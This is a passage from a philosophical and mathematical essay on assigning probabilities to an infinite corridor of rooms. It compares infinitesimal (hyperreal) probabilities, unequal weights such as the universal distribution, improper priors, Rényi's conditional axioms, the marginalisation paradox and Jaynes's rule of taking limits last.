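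In the corridor, regularity requires infinitesimals only if the rooms must also be treated equally, since the unequal weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on are all positive. On an interval, regularity requires them even if the weights are unequal, because only countably many points can have positive real probabilities.

### Hyperreal numbers

The proof that the rooms cannot all have the same positive probability p relied on the Archimedean property of the real numbers, which is that for any positive p, some whole number of copies of p adds up to more than 1. This property fails in number systems with infinitesimals. If p is infinitesimal, any finite number of rooms together still has an infinitesimal probability.

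Adding up the probabilities for the whole corridor is harder. An infinite sum of positive terms is usually defined as the least number that the partial sums never exceed, and p, 2p, 3p and so on have no such least number. If s is at least as large as all of them, then so is s − p, because (n + 1)p ≤ s implies np ≤ s − p. Georg Cantor thought a similar argument showed that even infinitely many infinitesimals could never reach an ordinary quantity. Ernst Zermelo answered that the argument shows only that this kind of sum does not exist.

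The hyperreal numbers, which Abraham Robinson put on a rigorous footing in the 1960s, allow a different kind of sum. The sequences 1, 1/2, 1/3, … and 1, 1/4, 1/9, … both have the ordinary limit 0, but the second falls much faster, and the two represent different hyperreal numbers. To construct the hyperreals, we treat each infinite sequence of real numbers as a number, and add and multiply sequences term by term. Two sequences count as the same number if they agree at a large set of positions, where an ultrafilter determines which sets are large. One sequence is smaller than another if its terms are smaller at a large set of positions. The real number 5 is the sequence 5, 5, 5, ….

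Let α be the sequence 1, 2, 3, …. It is larger than every whole number n, because all but finitely many of its terms exceed n. Its reciprocal 1/α is the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, …. These terms are all positive but eventually fall below any fraction 1/k, so 1/α is infinitesimal.

We need the ultrafilter so that we can divide. The sequences 0, 1, 0, 1, … and 1, 0, 1, 0, … multiply to 0, 0, 0, …, so one of them must be the number 0. The ultrafilter determines which, since it counts either the even positions or the odd ones as large.

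Every finite hyperreal number is infinitely close to exactly one real number, called its standard part. If a sequence has an ordinary limit, that limit is the standard part of the hyperreal number the sequence represents.

### Probabilities built from finite samples

Vieri Benci, Leon Horsten and Sylvia Wenmackers turned this into a theory of probability. Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers (2011), in *Non-Archimedean Probability*, replace Kolmogorov's axioms with five of their own:

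1. Every set of outcomes has a probability, which belongs to an ordered number system that contains the real numbers.
2. No probability is negative.
3. The set of all outcomes has probability 1, and no other set does.
4. The probabilities of two non-overlapping events add.
5. Given any non-empty finite set of outcomes, every event has a real conditional probability. The event's overall probability is the limit of these conditional probabilities as the finite sets grow, where "limit" has its hyperreal sense.

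The third axiom yields regularity, because an event with probability zero would leave its complement with probability 1.

The fifth axiom replaces continuity. Benci and colleagues show that, given Kolmogorov's other axioms, continuity is equivalent to a similar rule: if a growing sequence of events eventually includes each outcome, the probability of any event A is the ordinary limit of its probabilities given each event in the sequence. The new theory uses finite samples as the growing events. The standard theory could not do this for a uniform lottery, because the samples would have probability zero.

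The fifth axiom yields a replacement for countable additivity. For any collection of non-overlapping events, countable or not, probabilities add as usual within each finite sample, and the probability of the union is the limit of these finite sums. If the samples are the first n rooms of the corridor, each room in a sample has a share of 1/n. The shares add up to 1 for every n, so the limit of the sums is 1.

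This form of additivity, which philosophers call perfect additivity, applies to more collections than Kolmogorov's, but the terms alone no longer determine the total. Adding 1/α over all the rooms gives 1, while adding it over the even rooms gives about 1/2, even though both series are written 1/α + 1/α + 1/α + …. The total also depends on which rooms the sum covers and which samples are used to approach it.

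### Counting the corridor

If the samples are the first n rooms, the probability of any set of rooms is the hyperreal number represented by the sequence whose nth term is the fraction of the first n rooms that are in the set. For room 7, the sequence is 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1/7, 1/8, 1/9, …. It matches the sequence for 1/α from the seventh term on, so the probability of room 7 is 1/α.

| Set of rooms | Probability | Standard part |
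|---|---|---|
| Room 7 | 1/α | 0 |
| The first million rooms | 1,000,000/α | 0 |
| Squares | about 1/√α | 0 |
| Even rooms | 1/2 or 1/2 − 1/(2α) | 1/2 |
| Odd rooms | 1/2 or 1/2 + 1/(2α) | 1/2 |
| Every room except room 1 | 1 − 1/α | 1 |
| The whole corridor | α/α = 1 | 1 |

The infinitesimals separate room 7 from the squares, as natural density could not, and the squares are infinitely more probable.

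Multiplying a set's probability by α gives its numerosity, a measure of how many members it has, which for finite sets is the ordinary count. The corridor has numerosity α, and without room 1 it has α − 1. Numerosity follows the principle that a whole is larger than any of its proper parts. Cantor's theory of infinite size instead follows the principle that two sets have the same size if their members can be paired one to one. Both principles hold for finite sets, but no theory can keep both for infinite ones.

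When the manager of Hilbert's Hotel moves every guest up one room, the numerosity of the set of occupied rooms falls from α to α − 1, although nobody has checked out. The numerosity here is a property of the set of room numbers rather than of the guests.

The probability of getting an even-numbered room has two possible values, depending on the ultrafilter. Even rooms make up 1/2 of the first n rooms when n is even and 1/2 − 1/(2n) when n is odd. If the ultrafilter contains the set of even positions, α is even and the probability is exactly 1/2. Otherwise α is odd, the corridor has one more odd room than even rooms, and the probability is 1/2 − 1/(2α).

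Nothing about the corridor determines which of these is correct. Benci and colleagues point out that one can choose the answer by choosing the samples. If every sample has an even number of rooms, the even rooms get probability 1/2. If the sample sizes are the factorials 1, 2, 6, 24 and so on, the multiples of k get exactly 1/k for every k, because k divides every factorial from k! on. No choice gives every set exactly its natural density, because adding room 1 to the even rooms leaves the density at 1/2 but raises the probability by 1/α.

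Suppose instead that the nth sample consists of the first n odd rooms and the first 2n even rooms. The samples still grow to include every room, and every room still has the same infinitesimal probability, now 1/(3α), but the even rooms together have probability 2/3. The axioms allow this, so giving individuals equal probabilities does not determine the probabilities of infinite groups, just as it did not when each person had probability zero.

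### Rounding the infinitesimals away

If we replace every probability with its standard part, we get a finitely additive probability defined on every set of rooms, with 0 for each room and 1 for the whole corridor. When the samples are the first n rooms, it agrees with natural density wherever that density exists. Benci and colleagues regard de Finetti's approach as equally valid, and taking standard parts connects their theory to his.

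The two theories' probabilities differ only by infinitesimals, so the infinitesimal theory has almost the same difficulties as de Finetti's. In Dubins's example, suppose the uniform draw that follows heads gives each number probability 1/α. When you see the number 12, your probability for heads falls from 1/2 to less than 4,096/α, and you knew beforehand that a similar fall would follow whatever number appeared. The Dutch book with prices of 1/3, 1/9, 1/27 and so on also still works, because each price is more than 1/α.

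Pruss objects that every number is infinitely less likely in the uniform draw than in the halving draw, which gives number n probability 1/2ⁿ, so it seems impossible for both draws to have total probability 1. Benci and colleagues reply that a total depends on the method of summing as well as on the terms. Finite corridors make the reply easier to accept. With 1,000 rooms, the uniform draw is less likely than the halving draw to pick each of rooms 1 to 9, and more likely to pick each room from 10 on. With a million rooms, the change comes at room 20. It moves further away as the corridor grows, and in the infinite corridor every room is less likely in the uniform draw. That explains how the totals can agree, but the pair of draws still violates Easwaran's Comparative Principle, which someone may find harder to give up than equal probabilities.

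### Choosing an ultrafilter

Using 1/α as a probability requires choosing an α. This choice settles, for every set of whole numbers, whether α belongs to the hyperreal version of that set, just as it settles whether α is even or odd. The sets whose hyperreal versions contain α form an ultrafilter. Pruss (2025) uses this to prove, with help from Michael Nielsen, that there may be no way to specify α. Solovay showed that the usual axioms of set theory, if consistent, are compatible with every definable set being measurable. An ultrafilter of this kind is not measurable, so if every definable set is measurable, no formula can define a hyperreal number system together with one of its infinitesimals.

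The arbitrary choice of ultrafilter matters because it can change probabilities by more than an infinitesimal. It makes only an infinitesimal difference for the even rooms, but the rooms whose numbers begin with 1 can again have a probability infinitely close to 1/9 or to 5/9, depending on the ultrafilter. Kremer showed in 2014 that for a suitable set the standard part can be any rational number between 0 and 1. He suggested that this indeterminacy might be "a feature, not a bug", since nobody has a clear intuition about the probability of such a set.

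Benci and colleagues accept the result, but they reply that standard probability also contains an arbitrary choice about which sets get a probability. They add that we need not pick one ultrafilter, because we can keep the whole family of admissible probabilities and rely only on what is true in all of them. For example, a set whose probability varies between about 1/3 and 2/3 is a better bet than the multiples of 4 whichever ultrafilter we choose.

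They also say that the family can guide choices that real-valued probabilities don't settle. Some ultrafilters make the odd rooms slightly more likely than the even ones and none do the reverse, so it may be reasonable to prefer betting on odd. This is a poor reason for an occupant of the corridor, because swapping the numbers on rooms 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on would make the people now in odd rooms the worse bet.

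Bottazzi and Katz argue that the usual requirements do not pick out a unique real-valued model either. Their example is a pointer that can stop anywhere on a circle. Its supposed natural model is Lebesgue measure, but given the axiom of choice, that measure can be extended to additional sets in many ways while staying countably additive and unchanged by rotations. Banach proved that finitely additive extensions to every set exist, but these are not unique. Their argument is a fair answer to anyone who makes uniqueness a condition of acceptability. However, the extensions all agree on every set that Lebesgue measure covers, so one can avoid choosing among them by assigning probabilities only to those sets. Infinitesimal probabilities always require a choice of model, since even the probability of room 7 depends on it.

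### Williamson's run of heads

In 2007 Timothy Williamson published an objection that does not depend on ultrafilters. In his example, someone tosses a fair coin once a second forever. Let H be the event that every toss lands heads, and H′ the event that every toss from the second onwards lands heads.

1. H happens exactly when the first toss lands heads and H′ happens. The tosses are independent, so P(H) = ½ P(H′).
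2. The tosses from the second onwards are an endless run of fair tosses, just like the whole run. So P(H) = P(H′).
3. Both equations hold only if P(H) = P(H′) = 0.

Infinitesimal probabilities don't solve the problem, because two infinitesimals can still be different numbers. Benci and colleagues construct such probabilities for lotteries, and their construction fits the corridor well. Each of the α occupants, where α is an infinite number, has probability 1/α. If you learn that you are not in room 1, the probability of each remaining room rises to 1/(α − 1). But a corridor that starts at room 2 is just like one that starts at room 1, so it seems each room should have probability 1/α again.

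They reply that the argument mixes two models. In one, the outcomes are all the original rooms, and excluding room 1 gives 1/(α − 1). In the other, we renumber the remaining rooms from 1 and start again, which gives 1/α, but α now counts a different collection of rooms. A contradiction would follow only if both models had to give the same value. Williamson's second step switches models in the same way, since it treats the second toss as if it were the first. Ruth Weintraub had already answered Williamson in 2008 by noting that the later tosses are only part of the whole run.

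The reply removes the contradiction, but the resulting probability depends on the choice of starting point. Suppose builders demolished a room at the front of the corridor before anyone moved in. Your probability of being in a given remaining room is 1/α if the model includes the demolished room and 1/(α − 1) if it doesn't, even though nobody ever occupied that room. The philosopher Matthew Parker objects that such probabilities depend on matters outside the events themselves, and his objection seems fair when the probability is supposed to express your ignorance of who you are.

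Bottazzi and Katz argue that an endless sequence of tosses numbered 1, 2, 3, ... is already a mathematical model of something vaguer, a vast number of tosses. We could instead model this with H tosses, where H is an infinitely large hyperreal whole number. The probability that every toss lands heads is then 1/2ᴴ. Removing one toss leaves H − 1 tosses, and the probability that they all land heads is 1/2ᴴ⁻¹, so the two probabilities differ, as we would expect. This works well where infinity stands in for a very large finite number, as it usually does in models of markets or random number generators. It does not help someone who takes seriously the possibility that there are infinitely many people, one for each whole number. Bottazzi and Katz doubt that any phenomenon worth modelling involves a physical infinity, such as infinitely many galaxies, but the question about the corridor does involve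 one.

Pruss instead argues against infinitesimals using infinitely large whole numbers. Suppose M is infinite but much smaller than α, for example √α rounded down. The numbers from 1 to M include every ordinary whole number, because M is larger than all of them. A fair draw from 1 to M seems to give each number a probability of 1/M, which is larger than the 1/α each gets in a draw from the ordinary whole numbers alone. The lottery with more tickets would then give each ticket a better chance. Benci and colleagues answer that 1/M comes from a different theory of probability. Their own construction, applied to the numbers from 1 to M, gives each of them less than 1/α, as it should. This answer and the one to Williamson both require us to choose a single model before comparing any two infinitesimals.

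### Surplus structure and lost symmetries

Easwaran argues in a 2014 essay that hyperreal probabilities contain more detail than the situation supplies. "Room 7 or room 8" is likelier than "room 7" because the first set includes the second, but inclusion doesn't determine how the odd rooms compare with the even ones. Real-valued probabilities leave out some of the ordering that inclusion gives, and hyperreal ones add to it arbitrarily. He prefers the omission, because a person who gives two events probability zero can still notice that one includes the other and bet on the larger. He also argues that physical agents cannot have hyperreal degrees of belief, since standard real numbers can describe every physical quantity. Benci and colleagues decline to tie probability theory to present physics or to the capacities of actual agents.

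Bottazzi and Katz respond to the charge of surplus by pointing to a version of the theory that adds no numbers. In the 1970s Edward Nelson added one word, "standard", to the language of set theory, along with rules for using it. Infinitesimals are then ordinary real numbers smaller than every positive standard one. This answers the objection about extra numbers, but anyone who wants a probability for being in room 7 still has to choose one of these infinitesimals, and nothing about the corridor favours one over another.

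Pruss (2018), in *Underdetermination of infinitesimal probabilities*, shows that any regular probability with infinitesimal values can be replaced by another that has the same intuitive features but different infinitesimals. One method is to split each probability into its standard part and an infinitesimal remainder, then double the remainder. Room 7's probability rises from 1/α to 2/α, while the whole corridor still has probability 1 because its remainder was 0. The ordering of events by probability is unchanged, finite sums still hold, and no possible event has probability 0. The number of rooms, α, therefore no longer seems to determine the probability of each room.

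Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers's limit rule excludes the doubled version, since room 7 has a share of 1/n in the nth sample and the limit of 1/n is 1/α. Bottazzi and Katz object that the doubled function is "external", meaning that Robinson's general method for carrying theorems over from real to hyperreal numbers does not apply to it. These are good reasons for a mathematician to prefer 1/α, but neither is a reason to think that an occupant who chose 2/α would be mistaken about the corridor.

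Regularity also breaks symmetry. Shifting the set of all rooms one place along removes room 1, so the set's probability must fall. Shifts can also change the probability of sets that seem evenly spread, such as the odd rooms. One shift turns the odd rooms into the even rooms, and a second turns those into the odd rooms without room 1. The two shifts together lower the probability by 1/α, so at least one of them changes it.

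Rotation has the same effect on a circle. Suppose we mark a point, move round by an arc equal to the radius, mark another point, and repeat forever. We never return to an earlier mark, so rotating the whole set by one step removes only the first point. A regular probability must therefore give the rotated set a lower probability, although rotation should not change it. Bottazzi and Katz use models with an infinitely large hyperreal number of equally likely points, and prove that no such model is unchanged by every rotation. Some are unchanged by every rotation through a rational fraction of a turn, and Bottazzi and Katz argue that nobody has shown that a model of a physical spinner must have more symmetry than this. Pruss prefers Lebesgue measure, because keeping some symmetries and abandoning others seems ad hoc.

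### What a positive probability adds

If you are the person in the corridor, giving each room probability 1/α rather than 0 lets you compare individual rooms and condition on them. You are a thousand times as likely to be in one of the first thousand rooms as in room 7. Given that you are in room 7 or room 8, the probability of room 7 is (1/α)/(2/α) = 1/2, with no separate assumption. If you open the door and see a 7, ordinary conditioning raises your probability for room 7 from 1/α to 1. These results don't depend on which infinitesimal you chose, since it cancels out of every ratio.

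Infinitesimal probabilities add little to decisions. If your probability of being in room 7 is 1/α, where α is infinite, a prize of £1 for being in that room is worth £1/α to you, which is more than nothing but less than any positive real amount. You would accept the chance of the prize for free but would not pay a penny for it, even if the prize were £1 million. An infinitesimal probability can therefore break a tie between two options, but it cannot outweigh a non-infinitesimal difference in their expected value unless the prize is infinitely large.

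Taking conditional probabilities as basic also gives the ratios without infinitesimals. Popper functions do this using only real numbers. They give room 7 an overall probability of 0 and a probability of 1/2 given room 7 or room 8. Benci and colleagues report a theorem by Hazel Brickhill and Horsten that for every Popper function there is a probability of the kind Benci and colleagues use that is infinitely close to it everywhere, and the reverse also holds. Popper functions lack the finer ordering of infinite sets, such as a slight preference for odd rooms over even ones, which is the part that depends on the ultrafilter and on how the rooms are numbered.

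## Unequal weights and weights with an infinite total

An occupant of the corridor who wants to keep countable additivity can give the rooms either unequal probabilities that add up to 1 or equal weights with an infinite total. Unequal probabilities are the more conventional choice because they obey all of Kolmogorov's axioms. They also give every set of rooms a probability, the sum of its members' probabilities, without an ultrafilter or a Banach limit.

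### Why a finite group must get most of the probability

If your probabilities for the rooms are countably additive, then for any positive number ε, some finite set of rooms has a probability greater than 1 − ε. The proof uses Kolmogorov's axiom of continuity.

1. Let Tₙ be the event that your room number is above n. Each of these events contains the next, and no room belongs to all of them.
2. By the axiom, P(Tₙ) tends to 0 as n grows, so P(Tₙ) is below ε for some n.
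3. The first n rooms therefore have a probability greater than 1 − ε.

The proof works however the rooms are numbered. Renumbering them can change which people you favour, but there will always be a finite group that you are 99 per cent sure you belong to.

The size of the group depends on how fast the probabilities fall. If room n has probability 1/2ⁿ, the first ten rooms together have probability 1 − 1/2¹⁰, or about 99.9 per cent. Weights proportional to 1/n² fall more slowly. The terms 1/n² add up to π²/6, or about 1.645, and dividing each by this total gives probabilities that put 99 per cent on the first 61 rooms and 99.9 per cent on the first 608. The average room number is 2 with the first set of probabilities and infinite with the second, but both put nearly all the probability near the front of the corridor.

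Much slower declines are possible. If the probability that my number is above n is ln 2/ln(n + 2), the first 1.3 × 10³⁰ rooms or so together have 99 per cent of the probability, although room 1 alone has 37 per cent. You could also give the first trillion rooms equal probabilities and let the probabilities fall only after that.

None of these choices avoids the betting problem that the halving weights cause. Whatever probabilities the occupants share, there is some N for which each of them is 99 per cent sure of being among the first N. If they all bet on being in that group, N people win and infinitely many lose.

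One reply is that "almost everyone loses" presupposes an ordering, because a proportion of an infinite population depends on the order in which we count people. This is right for infinite groups but not for the first N people, because a finite group's share tends to zero in every ordering, and we can say "all but N people lose" without choosing an ordering. For an infinite group such as the occupants of the odd rooms, the proportion does depend on the order. It is half if we count along the corridor, but two thirds if we count two odd rooms for every even one. The halving weights give the odd rooms probability 2/3, so we cannot object that this probability goes against the proportions.

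Another reply accepts the proportions but objects that they need not be the only basis for favouring some probabilities over others. Wenmackers cites Dorr and Frank Arntzenius for this objection. In a message to an online mailing list, Leahy (2005) agrees with another contributor that we always have to assume a measure, even on a finite set, and adds that a measure can seem so natural that we forget we have assumed it.

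This treats equal and unequal weights alike, which is hard to accept in small cases. Suppose an attendant tells the people in rooms 1 and 2 that they are in one of those two rooms. Under the halving weights, each gives room 1 a probability of 2/3 and would pay 60p for a bet that returns £1 if they are in room 1. Together they pay £1.20 and get back £1. Neither is irrational by their own standards, since each cares only about their own winnings. But they have the same evidence, and apart from the weights, the person in room 2 has no reason to expect to lose.

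### Weights that follow description length

A defender of unequal weights therefore needs a reason to favour some rooms, and one candidate is that they are easier to describe. A simple scheme writes each room number in binary and adds zeros in front, one fewer than the number of digits, so that a reader can tell where the number ends. Room 1 becomes 1, rooms 2 and 3 become 010 and 011, and rooms 4 to 7 have codes of five digits. If each room has the weight 1/2ᵏ, where k is the length of its code, room 1 gets 1/2, rooms 2 and 3 get 1/8 each, and rooms 4 to 7 get 1/32 each. The group totals are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1, with 99.9 per cent of the weight on the first 1,023 rooms.

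The universal distribution, which grew out of work by Ray Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin, allows any computer program to serve as a description. The weight of a number is the probability that a universal Turing machine, an abstract computer that can run any program, prints it when fed random binary digits. This probability is roughly 1/2 to the power of the length of the shortest program that prints the number. A larger number can therefore have more weight than a smaller one. A short program can print a 1 followed by a hundred zeros, so that number has far more weight than a typical fifty-digit number, whose digits a program has to list.

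Hal Finney's *Summary of UDASSA* applies this distribution to the question of who you are. The acronym stands for "universal distribution" plus "absolute self-selection assumption", under which you regard your present moment of experience as a random selection from all such moments. Moments with a higher weight are more likely to be yours. Finney suspects that most of an observer's weight comes from programs with two parts, one that generates a universe and one that finds the observer in it. In the corridor everyone shares the first part, so your probability of being in a room depends on how long a program it takes to find that room. This works for an infinite population because the programs get longer and the total weight stays finite.

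The main mathematical attraction of the universal distribution is dominance, which means that for any other distribution a computer could calculate, the universal weights never fall below some fixed fraction of that distribution's weights. Someone who uses the universal distribution can therefore be wrong by at most a constant factor. But the constant can be enormous, and it depends on the choice of universal machine. For any room, say room 7,349, there is a machine with a one-digit program for finding it. Leahy points out that different arguments lead to different "natural" measures on the same set, such as the universal distribution and equal weights on the whole numbers.

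It is also unclear why a short description should make you more likely to be the person described. Favoring short descriptions is plausible for rival laws of nature, because only one set is true and it seems sensible to try the simple ones first. In the corridor, however, every description picks out someone who exists. If the corridor had one staircase, the person beside it would be easy to describe, but they would be no more real than anyone else and would have no more evidence of being beside it.

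Gunter (2019), in *Anthropic reasoning in infinite worlds*, allows unequal weights because you might be more likely to find yourself a fully awake adult than an insect. These weights depend on what an experience is like, so they are the same for people who cannot tell their experiences apart. Every occupant of the corridor therefore has the same weight, and the total is infinite.

### Equal weights with an infinite total

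Gunter accepts this and gives each moment of experience a weight of 1, even in an infinite world. Statisticians call a starting weighting with an infinite total an improper prior. On the corridor, Gunter's weighting is the counting measure, which is countably additive and treats all rooms alike however they are numbered. The only property it does not have is a total of 1.

Ratios of finite weights are meaningful, and they match the ratios given by equal infinitesimal probabilities. For example, given that you are in one of the first thousand rooms, your room number is even with probability 1/2. Only ratios matter, so giving every room a weight of 5 instead of 1 changes nothing. But we cannot calculate an overall probability for room 7, because dividing its weight by the infinite total gives zero, as it does for every room. For the even rooms, we would have to divide infinity by infinity,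 which is undefined.

*Improper vs finitely additive distributions as limits of countably additive probabilities* (Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié, 2019) compares this prior with de Finetti's approach. Suppose we draw uniformly from the first n² even rooms together with the first n odd rooms, and let n grow. In the finitely additive limit, the even rooms have probability 1, but they have probability 1/2 if we instead draw from the first n rooms in order. The improper limit is the same in both cases, because any two rooms are equally likely once both are among the rooms we draw from.

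Their main theorem is that the two kinds of limit are almost unrelated. For example, a draw might, with probability 1/n, pick one of the first n rooms with weights proportional to their numbers, and otherwise pick uniformly from rooms n + 1 to n². As n grows, the probability of every single room tends to zero, and the probability of any set with a natural density tends to that density. Yet room 8 is twice as likely as room 4 once n reaches 8. The improper limit depends on the relative probabilities of single rooms, while the finitely additive limit depends on how the rest of the probability spreads out as it moves down the corridor.

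Updating on evidence can turn an improper prior into weights with a finite total. Suppose each room contains a box of cards numbered from 1 up to the room number. You draw a card without looking, read it and put it back.

1. Before the draw, every room has weight 1.
2. You draw a 5. This is impossible in rooms 1 to 4 and has probability 1/n in room n from room 5 on. The weights become 1/5, 1/6, 1/7 and so on, and their total is still infinite.
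3. You draw again and get a 3. The weights become 1/25, 1/36, 1/49 and so on, which add up to about 0.221.
4. Dividing by this total gives ordinary probabilities. You are in room 5 with probability 18 per cent, in one of rooms 5 to 9 with probability 52 per cent, and in room 100 or beyond with probability 4.5 per cent.

De Finetti's approach cannot get this result from the ratio formula, because if every room has probability 0, so does drawing a 5 and then a 3. Unequal weights give an answer, but it depends heavily on the weights.

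| Question | Weights 1/2ⁿ | Weights 1/n² | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Am I in room 7? | 0.8% | 1.2% | no value |
| Am I in one of the first ten rooms? | 99.9% | 94% | no value |
| Is my number even? | 33% | 25% | no value |
| Am I in room 7, given that I am in room 7 or 8? | 67% | 57% | 50% |
| Am I in room 5, after drawing 5 and 3? | 64% | 45% | 18% |

An occupant who starts with equal weights still has an infinite total after one card. Many statisticians treat that as a failure, but Taraldsen, Tufto and Lindqvist (2017), in *Improper posteriors are not improper*, argue that such a result is still informative. Their example is an unknown rate of random events, with a prior proportional to 1 divided by the rate. If no events occur during the first stretch of time, the total stays infinite, but high rates lose weight relative to low ones. Using this result as the prior for later observations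 eventually gives the same probabilities as analysing all the data together. Similarly, the card 5 rules out four rooms and makes room 10 half as likely as room 5.

### Rényi's conditional probabilities

In 1955 the Hungarian mathematician Alfréd Rényi published axioms for probability that make room for infinite totals. All probabilities in this theory are conditional. One starts with a family of permitted conditions, and each condition B has its own ordinary probability distribution, with a total of 1. The distributions must agree with one another: if B lies inside a larger condition C, then

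P(A | B) = P(A and B | C) / P(B | C).

In the corridor, we can condition on any non-empty finite set of rooms B, with P(A | B) equal to the fraction of B's rooms that belong to A. Given the first hundred rooms, room 7 has probability 1/100 and the pair of rooms 7 and 8 has probability 2/100. The ratio is 1/2, which is also the probability of room 7 given that pair, as the rule requires. Taraldsen and colleagues similarly interpret the uniform distribution on the whole real line as the family of uniform distributions on the intervals from −n to n. A measure with an infinite total is then shorthand for the family of ordinary probabilities it generates. According to *Conditional probability and improper priors* (2020), Rényi also showed that any such family is a limit of families that come from ordinary probabilities.

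The theory lets you condition on an event only if its weight is finite and positive. Drawing a 5 and then a 3 has a weight of about 0.221, so you can condition on it. Drawing a single 5 has infinite weight, and so does being in the corridor. This restriction makes the theory consistent but less useful to an occupant, who at the start knows only that they are somewhere in the corridor. *On Bayes' theorem for improper mixtures* (2011) reports a related worry among statisticians, that a prior with an infinite total no longer convincingly describes anyone's degrees of belief.

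### The marginalisation paradox

Weights with an infinite total cause further trouble when someone ignores part of the data. Mervyn Stone and Philip Dawid published a simple example in 1972, and *Marginalization paradoxes in Bayesian and structural inference* (Dawid, Stone and Zidek, 1973) gave a range of similar ones.

Suppose you test one light bulb of type A and one of type B. Their lifetimes, x and y, follow the exponential distribution, the standard model for failures that occur at a constant rate. You want to know θ, the average lifetime of type B divided by that of type A, and you think θ is equally likely to be 1 or 4. You know nothing about φ, the failure rate of type B, so you give it a flat prior over all positive numbers. Let z = y/x be the ratio of the two lifetimes.

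- Carla uses both lifetimes. Their joint density is θφ²e^(−φ(θx + y)). Adding this up over all values of φ leaves a weight for θ proportional to θ/(θ + z)³.
- Dev uses only z. Whatever the value of φ, the density of z is θ/(θ + z)².

If the two bulbs last equally long, so that z = 1, Carla gives θ = 4 a probability of 20 per cent and Dev gives it 39 per cent. Carla's answer depends on the lifetimes only through z, which Dev also knows. With proper priors they could not disagree, because Dev's probability would be the average of the answers Carla might reach for different values of x, and if those were all the same, his would equal hers.

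The paradox led Dennis Lindley, a leading Bayesian, to retract the approach of his 1965 textbook, which he had based on Rényi's axioms. He wrote in 1973 that the paradoxes were "too serious to be ignored" and that "impropriety must go".

Taraldsen and colleagues think Lindley gave up too soon. In their analysis, adding up the flat weights over φ and x gives infinity for every combination of θ and z, so the model does not determine the probability of θ given z alone. Dev has silently replaced it with a different model that starts from θ and z and leaves out φ. *On the proper treatment of improper distributions* (2017) states that one may drop x from the data only if z by itself has a σ-finite distribution, which it does not have here. A distribution is σ-finite if its possible values split into countably many groups of finite weight.

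This removes the contradiction, but it is uncomfortable to call Dev's calculation illegitimate. The density of z given θ doesn't depend on φ, so it seems odd that admitting ignorance of φ should stop us from using that density. In this example, the two formulas also agree under a prior with weights proportional to 1/φ instead of flat ones.

The same thing can happen in the corridor if an occupant lives forever, has forgotten both the room number and the date, and gives weight 1 to every combination of room and day. Rooms 7 and 8 then each have an infinite total over all the days, so once the date is ignored, the weights no longer imply even that the two rooms are equally likely.

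### Taking the limit last

Jaynes blamed paradoxes of this kind on doing arithmetic directly on infinite sets. His draft chapter *Paradoxes of Probability Theory* (1994) gives the rule that "passage to a limit should always be the last operation, not the first". One calculates the answer with a finite set or a proper prior, and only then takes the limit.

Jaynes applies the rule to a rectangular array, which we can read as a corridor of M rooms whose occupants live for N days. If all combinations of room and day are equally likely, then with 1,000 rooms and 1,000 days the probability that the day number is larger than the room number is 49.95 per cent. If you learn that you are in room 12, it rises to 98.8 per cent, and if you learn instead that it is day 12, it falls to 1.1 per cent. These figures don't conflict, because people in high-numbered rooms get low probabilities, such as 1 per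 cent in room 990. The average over all the rooms is still 49.95 per cent. In the infinite version every room has a finite number, so no room has a low probability to bring the average down, and each occupant who sees a room number becomes certain that the day number is larger.

The overall probability also depends on the shape of the array. When there are very many rooms, it is close to 1/2 if there are equally many days, 3/4 if there are twice as many days, and 1/4 if there are half as many. Jaynes concludes that the problem needs the ratio of rooms to days, and that going directly to the infinite set discards this information.

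The rule also explains Carla and Dev's disagreement. Suppose φ is uniform between 0 and 1,000 failures a year. Carla's answer now depends on x as well as z. When z = 1, her probability for θ = 4 falls from 80 per cent if both bulbs fail almost at once to 20 per cent if both last a year. Averaged over the possible lifetimes, it equals Dev's 39 per cent. It is close to 20 per cent if both bulbs last a day and a half, but under this prior the chance that they last that long is less than one in five. Raising the upper limit on φ shortens the day and a half in proportion, and the chance that both bulbs last the shorter time is still less than one in five. However high the limit, Carla's original formula is therefore noticeably wrong for most of the lifetimes we expect under the prior. *The Marginalization Paradox and the Formal Bayes' Law* (2007) reports that the paradox disappears if we treat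 improper inferences as probability limits. Roughly, this means accepting an answer only if proper priors come close to it for nearly all the data they lead us to expect.

Jaynes's rule is good advice when an infinite set stands in for a large finite one, as with the flat prior on φ, since nobody thinks a bulb could fail a googol times a second. It is less helpful to someone in a corridor that really is infinite. No finite corridor is the true one, so an immortal occupant has no basis for choosing whether to approach infinity with equal numbers of rooms and days or with twice as many of one as of the other.

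### What is typical

Some physicists use measures with infinite totals without trying to turn them into probabilities. Sheldon Goldstein, Roderich Tumulka and Nino Zanghì dropped the requirement of a finite total in 2016, and Wenmackers suggests that physics training makes this step feel natural. Physics students usually learn calculus and measure theory first and probability last, so a total of 1 seems the easiest condition to drop. Probabilists who learn Kolmogorov's axioms in order meet countable additivity last, and may be more willing to drop that axiom instead.

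A property counts as typical if the exceptions are negligible compared with the whole. The best-known example of this approach uses a measure that Gary Gibbons, Stephen Hawking and John Stewart proposed in 1987 for simple model universes, which look the same everywhere and in every direction. Its total is infinite because of the universes whose space is almost perfectly flat. Sean Carroll and Heywood Tam concluded in 2010 that almost all these model universes are nearly flat, so the flatness of ours needs no special explanation. Gibbons and Neil Turok had removed the infinity in 2008 by counting universes as the same if they are too flat for anyone to tell apart. They found that inflation, a brief period of very rapid expansion in the early universe, was exponentially unlikely. The two pairs reached very different conclusions from the same measure because they dealt with its infinite total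 differently.

A room number above a trillion is typical for an occupant of the corridor, because the rooms numbered up to a trillion have a total weight of a trillion and the rest have infinite weight. An even room number is neither typical nor untypical, because the even and odd rooms both have infinite weight. If an immortal occupant treats what is typical as certain, the conflict between room numbers and day numbers arises again.

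## Relabelling, and limits taken over space or time

The density and infinitesimal approaches both use the order of the rooms along the corridor to assign probabilities to infinite groups, but most people have no room number. Suppose countably infinitely many people live in identical sealed cabins that drift around, with no first cabin and no lasting neighbours. Someone could still number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, but any other numbering would do as well. If the choice of numbering is arbitrary, changing it should not change your probability of belonging to a particular group.

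### Why no additive probability survives every relabelling

The argument with four classes of rooms showed that indifference to numbering conflicts with finite additivity. A shorter proof numbers the people in any way and divides them into three groups. Group A contains those whose numbers leave remainder 1 when divided by 3, B those whose numbers leave remainder 2, and C those whose numbers are multiples of 3.

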